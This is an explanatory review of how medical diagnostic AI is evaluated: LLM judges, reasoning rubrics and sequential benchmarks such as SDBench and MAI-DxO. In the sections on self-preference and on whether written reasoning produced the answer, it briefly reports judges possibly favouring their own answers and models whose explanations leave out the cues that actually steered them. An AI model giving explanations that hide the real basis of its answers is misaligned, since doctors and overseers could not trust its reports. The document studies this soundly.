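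The correction also works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every model. Suppose two models are both right 80 percent of the time, but one writes long, persuasive answers and the judge's specificity falls to 0.6 for that model. The judge would give that model a score of 80 percent and the other 76 percent. Researchers therefore need doctors' scores for answers from each model they want to compare.

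### Models that grade themselves

One reason to expect such differences is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes a 2023 study of ordinary chatbot conversations by Zheng and colleagues that found self-preference in language models, along with preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position. Self-preference matters for medical benchmarks because the same few companies make both the best judges and the best models being judged.

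A high score for a judge's own answers doesn't prove self-preference, since those answers may really be better. Suppose model A gives its own answers 80 percent and model B's answers 70 percent. If B gives A's answers 75 percent and its own 65 percent, both judges put A ahead by ten points. A is a more lenient grader, but neither model is favouring itself. The combined self-preference of the two is

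(A's score for A − A's score for B) − (B's score for A − B's score for B)

which here is (80 − 70) − (75 − 65), or 0.

GRAND-ROUNDS tested whether language models favor their own answers when grading. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each answered the cases in four of the five tasks, then graded all three sets of answers. They showed no systematic self-preference. The test excluded the emergency patients because their records could not be sent to outside companies. GRAND-ROUNDS also retrained PrecepTron for the Landmark cases without any AI-written answers, to check whether it had learned to reward the style of a language model, and found no sign that it had.

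The billing-code test by Sarvari and Al-fagih also provides evidence against self-preference, since GPT-4.1 scored its own answers lower than GPT-4 Turbo did. But in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, GPT-4o ranked unlabelled answers from itself and two medical models, and its ratings differed considerably from those of four medical professionals. The paper suggests that GPT-4o may have recognised and favoured its own output. This is a guess, because a judge can differ from doctors for many other reasons.

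The instructions may explain some of the contrast. GPT-4o had to rank answers by accuracy, relevance and conciseness, which leaves more room for subjective judgment than scoring against a reference diagnosis on a points scale. Self-preference is therefore probably a small problem when a judge checks whether a list contains "pulmonary embolism", and a larger one when it decides which of two explanations is better.

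Judges can also share mistakes with the models they grade, a risk that the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists. If a model treats two different diseases as the same, a judge trained on similar text may do so too and accept the answer. The GRAND-ROUNDS test would not detect this if all three models made the same mistake, because none would favour its own answers over the others'.

### Judges or doctors

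The best argument for LLM judges is the amount of work grading takes. The chest-pain study required 15,600 grades. At a minute each, a doctor would need 260 hours and would have to start over if the rubric changed. Judges are also very accurate when the task is narrow enough. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for tasks such as finding a diagnosis's position in a list. The clinician who checked the work found that at least 95 percent of what the model identified was right, and that it identified at least 96 percent of what it should have.

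Doctors can question the reference diagnosis itself. A language model judge instructed to treat a faulty reference as correct will usually mark a right answer wrong, while a doctor may notice the problem. Doctors can also tell whether an answer that doesn't match the reference would still have led to the right treatment.

But a panel of doctors is not a fixed standard either. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement between LLM judges and humans of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting facts from notes, but only 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety. Physicians' agreement with each other on such tasks was not much higher, at 0.57 to 0.73. Much of the disagreement comes from questions that don't have a single right answer.

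In a Beijing study, doctors and AI graders ranked different models first. Beijing Daily's *首次大模型医学诊断能力测评在京完成* (2026) reports that Beijing Friendship Hospital and its partners gave five models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, real cases from seven hospital departments. More than 400 doctors scored the answers without knowing which model had written them, and AI graders scored them too.

Li Jian, a radiologist on the team, blames the AI graders for recognising only the standard answer when real cases often have several. For chest pain, a heart specialist would look first for coronary disease and a lung specialist might think of a pulmonary embolism, and neither would be wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the doctors also disagreed with each other. Senior and junior doctors rated the models differently, and ratings also varied by region, so a different panel might have ranked yet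 another model first. The newspaper gives no scores, and the top models may have been almost tied.

Researchers can combine the two kinds of grader by having doctors score a sample and a judge score the rest. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, had doctors rate answers to 110 NEJM cases and used the ratings to calibrate a judge, which then graded 3,040 reports on 190 other cases. Using separate cases keeps the judge from being adjusted to the ones that decide the ranking. Doctors would also have to score some of those reports to show how well the calibration carried over.

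## Scoring the reasoning as well as the diagnosis

A grader who checks only the diagnosis can't tell a good argument from a lucky guess. Suppose a model answers topic 5 with "pulmonary embolism, because a raised D-dimer proves there is a clot in the lung". The diagnosis is probably right, but the argument is bad. D-dimer also rises after an operation, so nearly every patient on a surgical ward has a raised level, with or without a clot in the lung.

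A second model cites the operation, the two weeks in bed and the tender calf. It ranks pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, and recommends a scan to decide between them. If the scan showed pneumonia, the model's first diagnosis would be wrong even though its reasoning from the available facts was good, and the scan it recommended would have revealed the mistake.

Models seem to reach correct answers for bad reasons fairly often. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 reached the correct diagnosis for incorrect reasons in up to a third of cases. Shen and colleagues tested their own medical model on 300 decisions from guidelines excluded from its training. It chose the correct action in 68.3 percent of the decisions, but two LLM judges found that its stated conditions supported the correct action in only about 59 or 60 percent of the 300. So roughly one in eight of its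 correct decisions lacked a sound justification.

### Marks for a well-argued note

Medical teachers already had rubrics for grading the reasoning in trainees' notes. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, trace the most widely used one, R-IDEA, to the 2015 rubric IDEA. Graders using IDEA agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.64. A study of R-IDEA, the revised version, reported 0.84.

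R-IDEA has four parts, worth ten points in total:

| Part | Points | What could earn them in topic 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | A sentence linking the new breathlessness to recent surgery, bed rest and a sore calf |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | Pulmonary embolism first, then pneumonia and other sensible possibilities |
| Explanation | 0–2 | Why bed rest and a tender calf suggest a clot |
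| Alternatives | 0–2 | What speaks for and against pneumonia |

The model that relied on the D-dimer alone would lose most of these points. R-IDEA has no reference rationale, so a doctor can give full marks to any sensible argument.

Strong models reached the top of this scale two years ago. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, two physicians graded answers to 20 teaching cases, each divided into four stages. OpenAI's o1-preview got a perfect ten on 78 of the 80 answers, compared with 47 for GPT-4, 28 for senior doctors and 16 for trainees. The researchers had prompted o1-preview to give a summary of the problem, a ranked differential diagnosis and a justification, which closely match the rubric's headings.

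A perfect score also doesn't mean that a model has thought of everything important. The same study measured the share of diagnoses a doctor must not miss that appeared in the first-stage lists. The median for o1-preview was 92 percent, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or the doctors. This comparison used only 18 cases, so it could have missed a real difference. Still, the large gap in R-IDEA scores is probably due in large part to how fully each answer was written out.

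### Counting a clinician's reasons

MedCaseReasoning, the benchmark built from published case reports, compares the model's reasoning with what the patient's doctors wrote. A language model first extracts the doctors' reasons as a list. A second one checks which of them appear in the reasoning of the model under test. For each case,

recall = reasons that appear in the model's reasoning / all the doctors' reasons

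and the benchmark averages this over all the cases.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a patient who developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, an inherited build-up of copper. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia for three reasons. They found no build-up of copper, the level of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus had not risen before the psychosis began, and no other illness or drug use explained it. A small Llama model gave only the first reason, so its recall was 1/3. After training on other case reports, it gave all three and scored 3/3.

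The second answer also contains an obvious mistake. The model considers whether the patient's body is rejecting the liver because of missed doses of tacrolimus, and dismisses this because the drug level was low. But missed doses would produce a low level. Recall counts only the doctors' reasons, so nothing else the model writes can lower its score.

Wu and colleagues did not penalise extra reasons, because a case report rarely lists every valid one. This is fair, but it rewards models for writing more. Across the models they tested, the correlation between recall and reasoning length was 0.79. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall, 64.2 percent, but this is a best-case figure. Wu and colleagues ran it ten times on each case and scored the reasoning from a run with the right diagnosis whenever there was one.

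### Matching findings to diagnoses

The clinical reasoning task in CPC-Bench penalises extra claims. Buckley and colleagues break each argument into triples of a diagnosis, a finding and whether the finding supports or counts against the diagnosis. The reference triples come from the expert's discussion in the published conference. An LLM judge decides which of the model's triples match the reference triples on all three parts.

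Suppose an expert and a model both discussed topic 5 and produced these triples:

| Diagnosis | Finding | Direction | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | Two weeks in bed | For | Yes | No |
| Pulmonary embolism | Tender calf | For | Yes | Yes |
| Pulmonary embolism | Raised D-dimer | For | Yes | Yes |
| Pulmonary embolism | Recent operation | For | No | Yes |
| Pneumonia | Faint breath sounds | For | Yes | No |
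| Pneumonia | Faint breath sounds | Against | No | Yes |
| Wound infection | Clean wound | Against | Yes | No |

The model has four triples, the expert has five, and two match. The scores are therefore

precision = matches / model's triples = 2/4 = 0.50

recall = matches / expert's triples = 2/5 = 0.40

Of the model's four claims, only the claim that faint breath sounds are evidence against pneumonia is medically wrong. The operation does make a clot more likely, but the expert didn't mention it, so citing it lowers precision as much as the error does. If the judge treated "recent operation" and "two weeks in bed" as the same finding, precision would rise to 0.75 and recall to 0.60.

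If the expert discussed only six of the ten diagnoses that CPC-Bench asks for, nothing the model writes about the other four can match.

Triples also leave out how strongly a finding supports a diagnosis. "A raised D-dimer proves there is a clot" and "a raised D-dimer makes a clot slightly more likely" become the same triple. A model that gave only the first statement would have a precision of 1/1, even though this is the bad argument from the start of this section. Its recall would be only 1/5, so the two scores have to be read together.

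### Following the argument step by step

*DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to score the whole path from a finding to a diagnosis. Nine physicians annotated 511 hospital notes from MIMIC-IV. They marked each relevant observation, explained why it mattered and linked it to a diagnosis on a flowchart based on medical guidelines. If a note had too little evidence for the final diagnosis, the physicians added plausible findings to it.

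Suppose the physicians marked five observations in a note and the model marked six, with four in common. Together they marked seven distinct observations, so the model scores 4/7, or 0.57, for finding the evidence. If three of the four shared observations also have a matching explanation and diagnosis, the score for the full argument is 3/7, or 0.43. Wang and colleagues call this second score "faithfulness", but it measures agreement with the physicians. Other researchers use the word for whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer.

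In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) examine how the diagnosis develops. They divided exam questions from MedQA into steps, such as the patient's history, the physical examination and the blood tests. At each step the model must say what it suspects, and it loses credit for being wrong or too specific. If the history justifies only "respiratory disorder", then "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" doesn't count as correct. The main score covers only these suspicions. One physician graded the written reasons for just 20 problems.

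The best model, o3-mini, scored 0.72 out of 1 when it saw the reference suspicions from earlier steps. When it saw its own earlier suspicions instead, its score fell to 0.10, and it did not recover from any of 275 wrong suspicions. Choi and colleagues conclude that early errors carry forward and are a fundamental obstacle to using such models in clinics.

Their other results make this hard to believe. The score fell by 0.52 even at the first step, where there are no earlier suspicions to carry an error forward. In a separate test on 75 cases, Choi and colleagues replaced the most recent suspicion with one that was too broad, too specific or unrelated, and o3-mini's score never fell by more than 0.05. Something else about the set-up probably caused most of the drop.

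Zhao and colleagues instead divide a rubric's points among stages of reasoning. On their cases built around laboratory reports, ten models averaged 77 percent of the points for picking out the important information, but only 17 percent for matching it to medical evidence, which required stating the relevant rule and naming a source. Every model scored higher for applying the evidence, averaging 37 percent, so the models sometimes used a rule correctly without citing it.

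### Reasoning scores and accuracy

If these scores measure something useful, models that reason better should usually diagnose better. Across the models that Wu and colleagues tested, the correlation between recall and diagnostic accuracy was 0.71. Their method may account for some of this correlation, because more of the reasoning scored for a more accurate model came from correct answers. One exception to the pattern was MedReason-8B, a Llama model with extra training on artificial medical reasoning, which had lower recall than the original Llama (41 versus 45 percent) but higher accuracy on a single attempt (25 versus 16 percent).

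Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, used an adapted R-IDEA to score how models reasoned about 20 invented patients with blood cancers. The models had to request the results they wanted. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 1,008 pieces of reasoning from 17 models, and one of the researchers checked 50 of the grades. The average score was 8.2 out of 10, and 91 percent scored at least 6, a threshold that earlier researchers had proposed for high-quality reasoning. Yet the average accuracy of all 32 models in the study was 56 percent.

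The abstract describes the reasoning scores as having "decorrelated from accuracy", but the results give a correlation of 0.56. With only 17 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The evidence suggests that better reasoning scores go with better diagnoses, but it can't show how closely. The 91 percent and the 56 percent are on different scales, and the gap between them mostly shows that language models can easily score 6 out of 10.

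Braitsch and colleagues suggest that high scores may reflect arguments that are coherent at one point in a case, even if the model had gathered too little information. This seems right, since a model that never asked for a genetic test could reason well from its other results and still miss the exact type of leukaemia, much like the second model in topic 5.

Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, found almost no relation between accuracy and the structure of an argument. Five models each worked through 50 NEJM conferences with three prompts, producing 750 pieces of written reasoning. GPT-5.4 turned each piece into a graph, with findings and diagnoses as points and lines for the relations between them, such as a finding supporting one diagnosis or counting against another. Patel then compared pairs of graphs and found that their average similarity was 0.488 when two models both got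 a case right and 0.484 when both got it wrong.

This result provides little evidence about whether good reasoning leads to good diagnoses, because similar reasoning isn't necessarily good reasoning. Two models can reach the correct diagnosis through different sound reasoning, or both get it wrong because they made the same error.

### Similar patients and repeated runs

Patel mainly asked whether a model reasons similarly about similar patients, as experienced doctors are thought to do. The average similarity was 0.475 for pairs of cases in the same medical group and 0.472 for pairs in different groups. Patel concludes that the models are competent but not consistent.

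The measure may be too crude to detect consistency. About 89 percent of a typical similarity score came from the general form of the graphs, such as how often findings support diagnoses, and only about 0.3 percent from shared findings and diagnoses. Graphs still scored 0.466 after Patel shuffled their labels. When GPT-5.4 processed the same reasoning twice, the medical content of the two graphs had a similarity of only 0.43. Patel acknowledges that a better measure might find patterns this one missed. The groups were also broad. Two unusual lung diseases may share few findings, in which case a good doctor would also reason about them differently.

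Patel ran each model once per case and prompt, so the study doesn't show whether a model would give the same argument twice for the same patient. The best evidence on repeated runs is a 2025 test of diagnoses, in which Wu and colleagues ran o3 on MedCaseReasoning. The model was right in 47.0 percent of cases on a single attempt, and right at least once in ten attempts in 64.5 percent. So in at least 17 percent of cases, it was right on some attempts and wrong on others. In those cases, a score based on one run's reasoning depends partly on chance.

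### Different routes to the same diagnosis

Recall and triple matching both depend on the reference containing the reasons a good doctor would give. But one expert might diagnose the woman in topic 5 from her bed rest and sore calf, while another might start with the causes of sudden breathlessness and rule them out. The second expert could score badly against the first one's reasons. The references also have weaknesses, since doctors writing a case report give their reasons after they know the answer, and an expert at a conference can argue for the wrong disease.

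Wu and colleagues accept that their score measures how closely a model follows the habits of practising clinicians, and they don't treat any one report as the only correct way to reason. A second specialist's score would help readers interpret the models' results. If that specialist recalled only 60 percent of the first one's reasons, DeepSeek-R1's 64 percent would be excellent.

One reply to this objection is to require certain points but let the argument vary. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) gives credit to a valid alternative argument if it covers the same necessary decisions. For topic 5, any acceptable argument might have to consider a clot, explain the calf findings and call for a scan. Nobody has yet tested how consistently doctors can apply this rubric, and graders are likely to disagree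 more when they have more freedom. When Zhao and colleagues had physicians judge whether models had applied evidence correctly, individual physicians' kappas were only 0.48 to 0.69.

Another approach is to compare each step with the opinions of several experts. In a script concordance test, the test-taker reads a suspected diagnosis and a new finding, then rates how much the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 to +2. For topic 5, a question could be how a normal D-dimer affects the suspicion of a clot. The reference is a panel's answers, which allows for disagreement among experts. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues that gave 750 such questions to ten models. The models did much worse than on ordinary medical exams and chose −2 and +2 too often, which would be hard to see in a list of matched reasons. But this is a separate test and can't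 be used to grade an argument a model has written in its own words.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Buckley and colleagues told CaBot, their diagnostic system, to say "uh" and "um" in its narrated presentations so that it would sound more like a human expert. They also gave it two published discussions to imitate. CaBot's presentations may not show how it reached the diagnosis, just as its "um" doesn't show hesitation.

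There is good evidence that this can happen with language models in general. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues, who steered models' answers by adding irrelevant cues to the prompt. The models' explanations never mentioned those cues. In medicine, Jiang and colleagues found only one direct test, by Afolabi and colleagues (2026), who deleted steps from models' reasoning one at a time and checked whether the answer changed. Only about 10 percent of the steps affected the answer, and deleting a step improved the answer about as often as it made it worse.

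The other 90 percent may still have contributed to the answer. If a model's reasoning for topic 5 mentions the operation, the bed rest and the sore calf, any two of them may be enough to suggest a clot, so deleting one would change nothing even if the model had used all three. The study also tested only three models, and only on multiple-choice questions. *ASCENT* provides weak evidence that writing out reasons affects the answer. When Choi and colleagues asked for reasons first, the score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.51 to 0.59, while o3-mini's fell from 0.72 to 0.69.

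The strongest reply is that a written argument can be worth grading whatever produced it. A doctor can see that it is wrong to say the D-dimer proves a clot, and can examine the calf if the argument mentions it. Jiang and colleagues therefore score what they call "expressed" reasoning and say that the result is not evidence of the model's internal process. Rubrics for trainees have a similar limit, since a doctor may recognise a disease at once and work out the justification afterwards.

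This reply is enough if the score is meant to measure how useful an explanation is to its reader, but not if it's meant to help predict the model's answer for the next patient, because the explanation might leave out the real cause of the model's answers. Researchers can test for that by changing the case. If the explanation lists bed rest as the deciding factor, removing it from the case should make the model less confident of a clot. A change in the answer still wouldn't prove that the rest of the explanation was true.

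Outsiders can't see the full reasoning of some of the strongest models. Wu and colleagues could not calculate recall for o3, and Braitsch and colleagues left the GPT-5 and Gemini models out of their R-IDEA scores because those models provided only summaries of their reasoning.

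## Tests in which the model must ask for the findings

In a sequential test, the model starts with a few lines about the patient and must request the rest of the history, the examination and the test results before it names a disease. Anyone can then see what the model requested and when it stopped, even if the company hides the model's reasoning.

### What a full vignette hands over

To get the findings in topic 5, someone had to ask the woman how she had spent the time since her operation, press on her calf and order a D-dimer, a blood test that doctors mostly order when they already suspect a clot. A sequential version of the topic might open with only "a 56-year-old woman is short of breath and feels unwell". A model that never asked about recent operations could easily settle on pneumonia.

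Some benchmarks release the case in instalments rather than making the model ask for the findings, as CPC-Bench does in the task where o3 gained 28 percentage points between the first instalment and the fifth. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) split 1,089 published cases, including their medical images, into an average of 5.45 rounds. The best of 15 models, a version of GPT-5, got the diagnosis completely right in 34 percent of cases.

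In tests that present a case in instalments, the model still doesn't choose the findings, and their order can reveal what the patient's doctors suspected. If the next instalment is a scan of the lung arteries, they must have suspected a clot there.

### One patient, four steps

The chest-pain study by Wu and colleagues, whose grading an earlier section described, is fully sequential and includes the record of a complete episode. A 55-year-old man walks into an emergency department with severe chest pain and a pulse of 124. For three weeks the pain has come on after he walks about a block, and it gets worse when he breathes. He has never had a clot and has not been immobile. The model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, starts with this information.

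The model first requests an electrocardiogram. The program that holds the patient's record returns the machine's report, which shows a fast heartbeat but no sign of the kind of heart attack that needs an artery reopened at once, and adds $15 to the bill. To check the heart further, the model requests troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, for $45. The troponin is normal, but the same reply includes a D-dimer at four times the upper limit of normal.

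The model now ranks pulmonary embolism first and orders a CT scan of the lung arteries for $281. The scan shows clots in every lobe of the lungs. The model could order an ultrasound of the heart for $197 or repeat the blood test, but neither would change the diagnosis, so it stops and answers "acute pulmonary embolism". The total cost is $341. Stopping before the scan would have saved $281 but left the diagnosis unconfirmed.

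The model handled this patient well, but it never asked for the D-dimer. In this benchmark, a request for any blood test returns every result from the same sample, in this case all 36. The model therefore received the most important clue without requesting it, much as it would have from a vignette.

### Microsoft's 304 cases

The best-known sequential test is Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench. Nori, Daswani and colleagues built it from 304 consecutive NEJM conferences published between 2017 and 2025 (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). Each case opens with two or three sentences. The player, a model or a doctor, can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis.

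A second language model, o4-mini, acts as the gatekeeper. It has the whole published case, including the diagnosis, and follows rules that physicians wrote. It gives a finding only in response to a specific request, so it politely refuses a request for "blood work" but returns the result of a "complete blood count". It does not interpret results. If a single finding would prove the diagnosis, the gatekeeper reveals it only when the player orders the exact test that would show it.

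A visit covers questions and physical examination, and costs $300 however many questions the player asks. Ordering a test ends the visit, so going back to the patient afterwards costs another $300. A program converts each test into a standard billing code and looks up its price in a large American health system's 2023 list. The prices are rough but the same for every player, and without them the best strategy would be to order everything.

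At the end, o3 judges the diagnosis on a five-point scale, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

### Five doctors played by one model

Microsoft also built a system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), to take the test. It makes one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks that the requests are valid and the discussion is consistent. After debating, they ask a question, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

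Nori and colleagues tried several versions. In one, the panel sees estimated prices and can cancel tests to stay within a budget. In the most expensive, called the ensemble, several panels work on the case separately and another panel chooses the final answer. These are the main results from the 2025 preprint, in which every version of MAI-DxO shown ran on o3:

| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
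|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, the panel mainly saved money. Without a budget, it cut costs by 40 percent and solved about ten more of the 304 cases than o3 alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ensemble's gain in accuracy was significant. Weaker models benefited more from the panel, and the average improvement across models was 11 percentage points.

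One case shows where the savings came from. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected that antibiotics had poisoned the patient, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered early that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the case cost $795.

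Nori and colleagues read many of the cases on which o3 and the panel disagreed and found that o3 tended to stick to its first idea, while the panel looked for evidence against its own. This explanation is plausible, but they chose the examples by hand, and the ensemble's results show that some of the benefit can come from trying a case several times.

The developers designed MAI-DxO using 248 of the cases and kept the 56 most recent hidden until they had finished. It did about as well on the hidden cases as on the others, so it had probably not been tuned too closely to the first 248.

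### The doctors in the preprint

The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions to the same gatekeeper and had no time limit. They averaged 11.8 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. Together they gave 764 diagnoses, all on the 56 hidden cases. The best physician got 41 percent right.

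The generalists could not consult search engines, textbooks, colleagues or language models. Nori and colleagues banned searching because the cases and their answers are published online. The ban was sensible, but it meant the generalists had to diagnose some of the hardest cases in medicine from memory. In practice, many would have referred these patients to a specialist.

This also makes the costs hard to compare. The physicians' average of $2,963 covers the tests they ordered before answering, and their answers were wrong four times out of five. A real patient with a wrong diagnosis would need more tests, which the benchmark doesn't count.

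### From the preprint to the published paper

*Science* published the peer-reviewed version on October 22, 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that this version added a group of doctors who could look things up and a second set of cases.

| | 2025 preprint | October 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, NEJM cases | 79.9% with a budget, 85.5% for the ensemble | 83%, or 81% for a cheaper version |
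| Physicians without references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Physicians with textbooks and online references | Not tested | 36% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | Not tested | 80% |
| Physicians, emergency cases | Not tested | 47% |
| Cost of the cheaper MAI-DxO | $2,396, against $7,850 for o3 alone | Less than half that of the comparison systems |

MAI-DxO's accuracy hardly changed, but its lead over the doctors shrank as the conditions got closer to ordinary practice. The preprint's headline result was that the system was four times as accurate as physicians. Against physicians with references, it was 2.3 times as accurate, which Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) gives as "more than twice". On the emergency cases it was 1.7 times as accurate, though its lead there was still very large, at 33 percentage points.

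The new cases also help with a weakness that Nori and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint. Every NEJM patient had a serious and usually unusual illness, so the test could not show whether MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a minor illness. The second set consists of more typical emergency patients. Nori, Daswani and colleagues write in *SDBench* that it comes from hospital records in MIMIC. Emergency patients admitted to a hospital are still sicker than most people who see a doctor.

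Both versions use individual generalists as the comparison. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would handle such difficult cases in a real hospital. This is a fair objection to the claim that MAI-DxO is better than doctors at such cases, but most patients see a generalist first, and a tool that does better at that stage would be useful.

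The published paper also includes tests with GPT-5, a newer model than any in the preprint. 凤凰网's *顶刊给"AI医生"正名* (2026) describes one of the paper's cases, a patient who had fallen repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on the nerves, ordered several tests and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. With the panel, the system found that the patient had once had stomach bypass surgery and rarely ate fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

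### Findings the gatekeeper makes up

A published case reports only the tests that the doctors ordered and thought worth mentioning, but players often ask for others. In early trials, the gatekeeper answered such requests with "Not Available", and Nori and colleagues noticed that this revealed to players that they were on the wrong track. They changed the rule so that the gatekeeper invents a realistic result that fits the case, without telling the player that it is invented. The version released in 2026 still works this way.

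Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, which included both real and invented findings. They flagged eight as possible problems and decided after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis. This suggests that obvious hints were rare. But the reviewers were looking for inappropriate replies, so they may have missed normal-looking results that still helped the model too much.

The gatekeeper knows the diagnosis when it invents a result, so it may produce the textbook result more often than real patients would. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a pulmonary embolism or pneumonia, and a test is positive in 60 percent of patients with an embolism and 20 percent of those with pneumonia. A player who goes by the real result will be right

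0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70

or 70 percent of the time. If the gatekeeper always invents a positive result for embolism and a negative one for pneumonia, the same player will be right every time. A mediocre test has become a perfect one, and nobody reading the replies one by one would notice, because each of them is realistic.

Such a bias would favour players who order many tests that the original doctors did not. It might also favour language models over doctors, if the models associate the same textbook findings with a disease as the gatekeeper does. But a gatekeeper that fills the gaps with normal results could have the opposite effect and lead a good doctor away from the right diagnosis.

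Nori and colleagues could test whether the gatekeeper's invented results hint at the diagnosis by having it generate each result twice, once with access to the diagnosis and once without. If the tested model's accuracy fell in the second condition, some of its original score would have come from those hints. Results generated without the diagnosis might contradict the real findings more often, so doctors would have to check them too.

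### Real patients with chest pain

Benchmarks built on hospital records can give a model the patient's real results when it asks for them. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 2,400 patients from MIMIC-IV. The models had to request the examination and tests, and the open models of the time diagnosed the patients less accurately than doctors did. All the patients had one of four abdominal diseases, so the benchmark covered very little of what emergency doctors see.

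The chest-pain benchmark, released in November 2026, covers a much wider range of diagnoses. It contains 9,302 emergency visits, and the 15 most common diagnoses account for only about a third of them. The hospital wrote each patient's history afterward, so more than 8,000 of the histories revealed test results. Wu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each one as a doctor could have written it when the patient arrived. The model sometimes marked a revealing sentence as removed when it was still in the text, so they added a separate program to check.

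Wu and colleagues tested ten open models on 400 of the visits. They deliberately included more patients with dangerous conditions than usual, and 139 of the patients had a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism, a torn aorta or a collapsed lung. A dangerous miss is an answer that scores 1 or 2 out of 5 for one of these 139 patients. The table shows results for six of the models, working from text alone.

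| Model | Average score (1–5) | Median cost | Dangerous misses | Requests with no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | $105 | 30.2% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | $374 | 24.5% | 20.9% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 | 3.08 | $420 | 25.9% | 60.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | $341 | 35.3% | 27.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.91 | $425 | 37.4% | 32.6% |
| Lingshu-32B | 2.73 | $326 | 45.3% | 33.2% |

The best model was right for only about half of the patients. Its tests also cost by far the least, so ordering more tests did not make up for choosing them badly. It missed more of the dangerous conditions than the second-best model did, but the difference is about eight patients and could be due to chance. A research group can run all ten models on its own computers, and the strongest commercial models might do considerably better.

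Accuracy across the ten models was 75 percent for pulmonary embolism and below 50 percent for every other category. A single scan settles the diagnosis, and the models ordered it in 77 percent of the embolism cases. They were right in 84 percent of the cases where they ordered the scan and 44 percent of those where they didn't. When models missed an embolism, they had often ruled out a heart problem after a normal troponin result and never investigated the lungs.

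### Paying for tests that nobody did

This benchmark returns only real results. If the hospital did not do a test, the model is told that no result is available and is still charged. Real results avoid the gatekeeper's textbook bias, but a missing result reveals that the doctors did not order the test, which is the problem that led Microsoft to invent findings.

Whether a patient had a scan of the lung arteries could be a strong hint. Only 18 percent of the patients had one, and 3 percent had a pulmonary embolism as their main diagnosis. If nearly all of those with an embolism had the scan, the reply "no result" would practically rule out an embolism, even though it contains no finding about the lungs. Learning only that the scan exists would raise the probability from 3 percent to about 17 percent (3.1/18.1).

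Several models kept ordering the same missing test until they reached the limit of 20 steps. Hulu-Med, a medical model, made 1,969 requests for missing results over the 400 patients, which accounted for 84 percent of its spending. If such requests were free, it would move from ninth-cheapest to third-cheapest, while Llama-4-Scout, which mostly asked for tests that existed, would fall from third to last. The cost ranking therefore depends partly on how well a model's requests match the tests one Boston hospital ran, because a model is charged for a sensible test the hospital skipped but gets no information about the patient.

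### Emergency doctors on the same patients

Four emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou also took the test, with the patients divided among them. After Wu and colleagues removed cases that the doctors had rushed, 307 remained. The doctors were right in 36.8 percent of these cases and spent a median of $613. On the same patients, Qwen3.8-27B, which also had access to the heart tracings, was right in 57.0 percent and spent $105. The doctors missed 33.6 percent of the dangerous conditions, and the model missed 24.8 percent.

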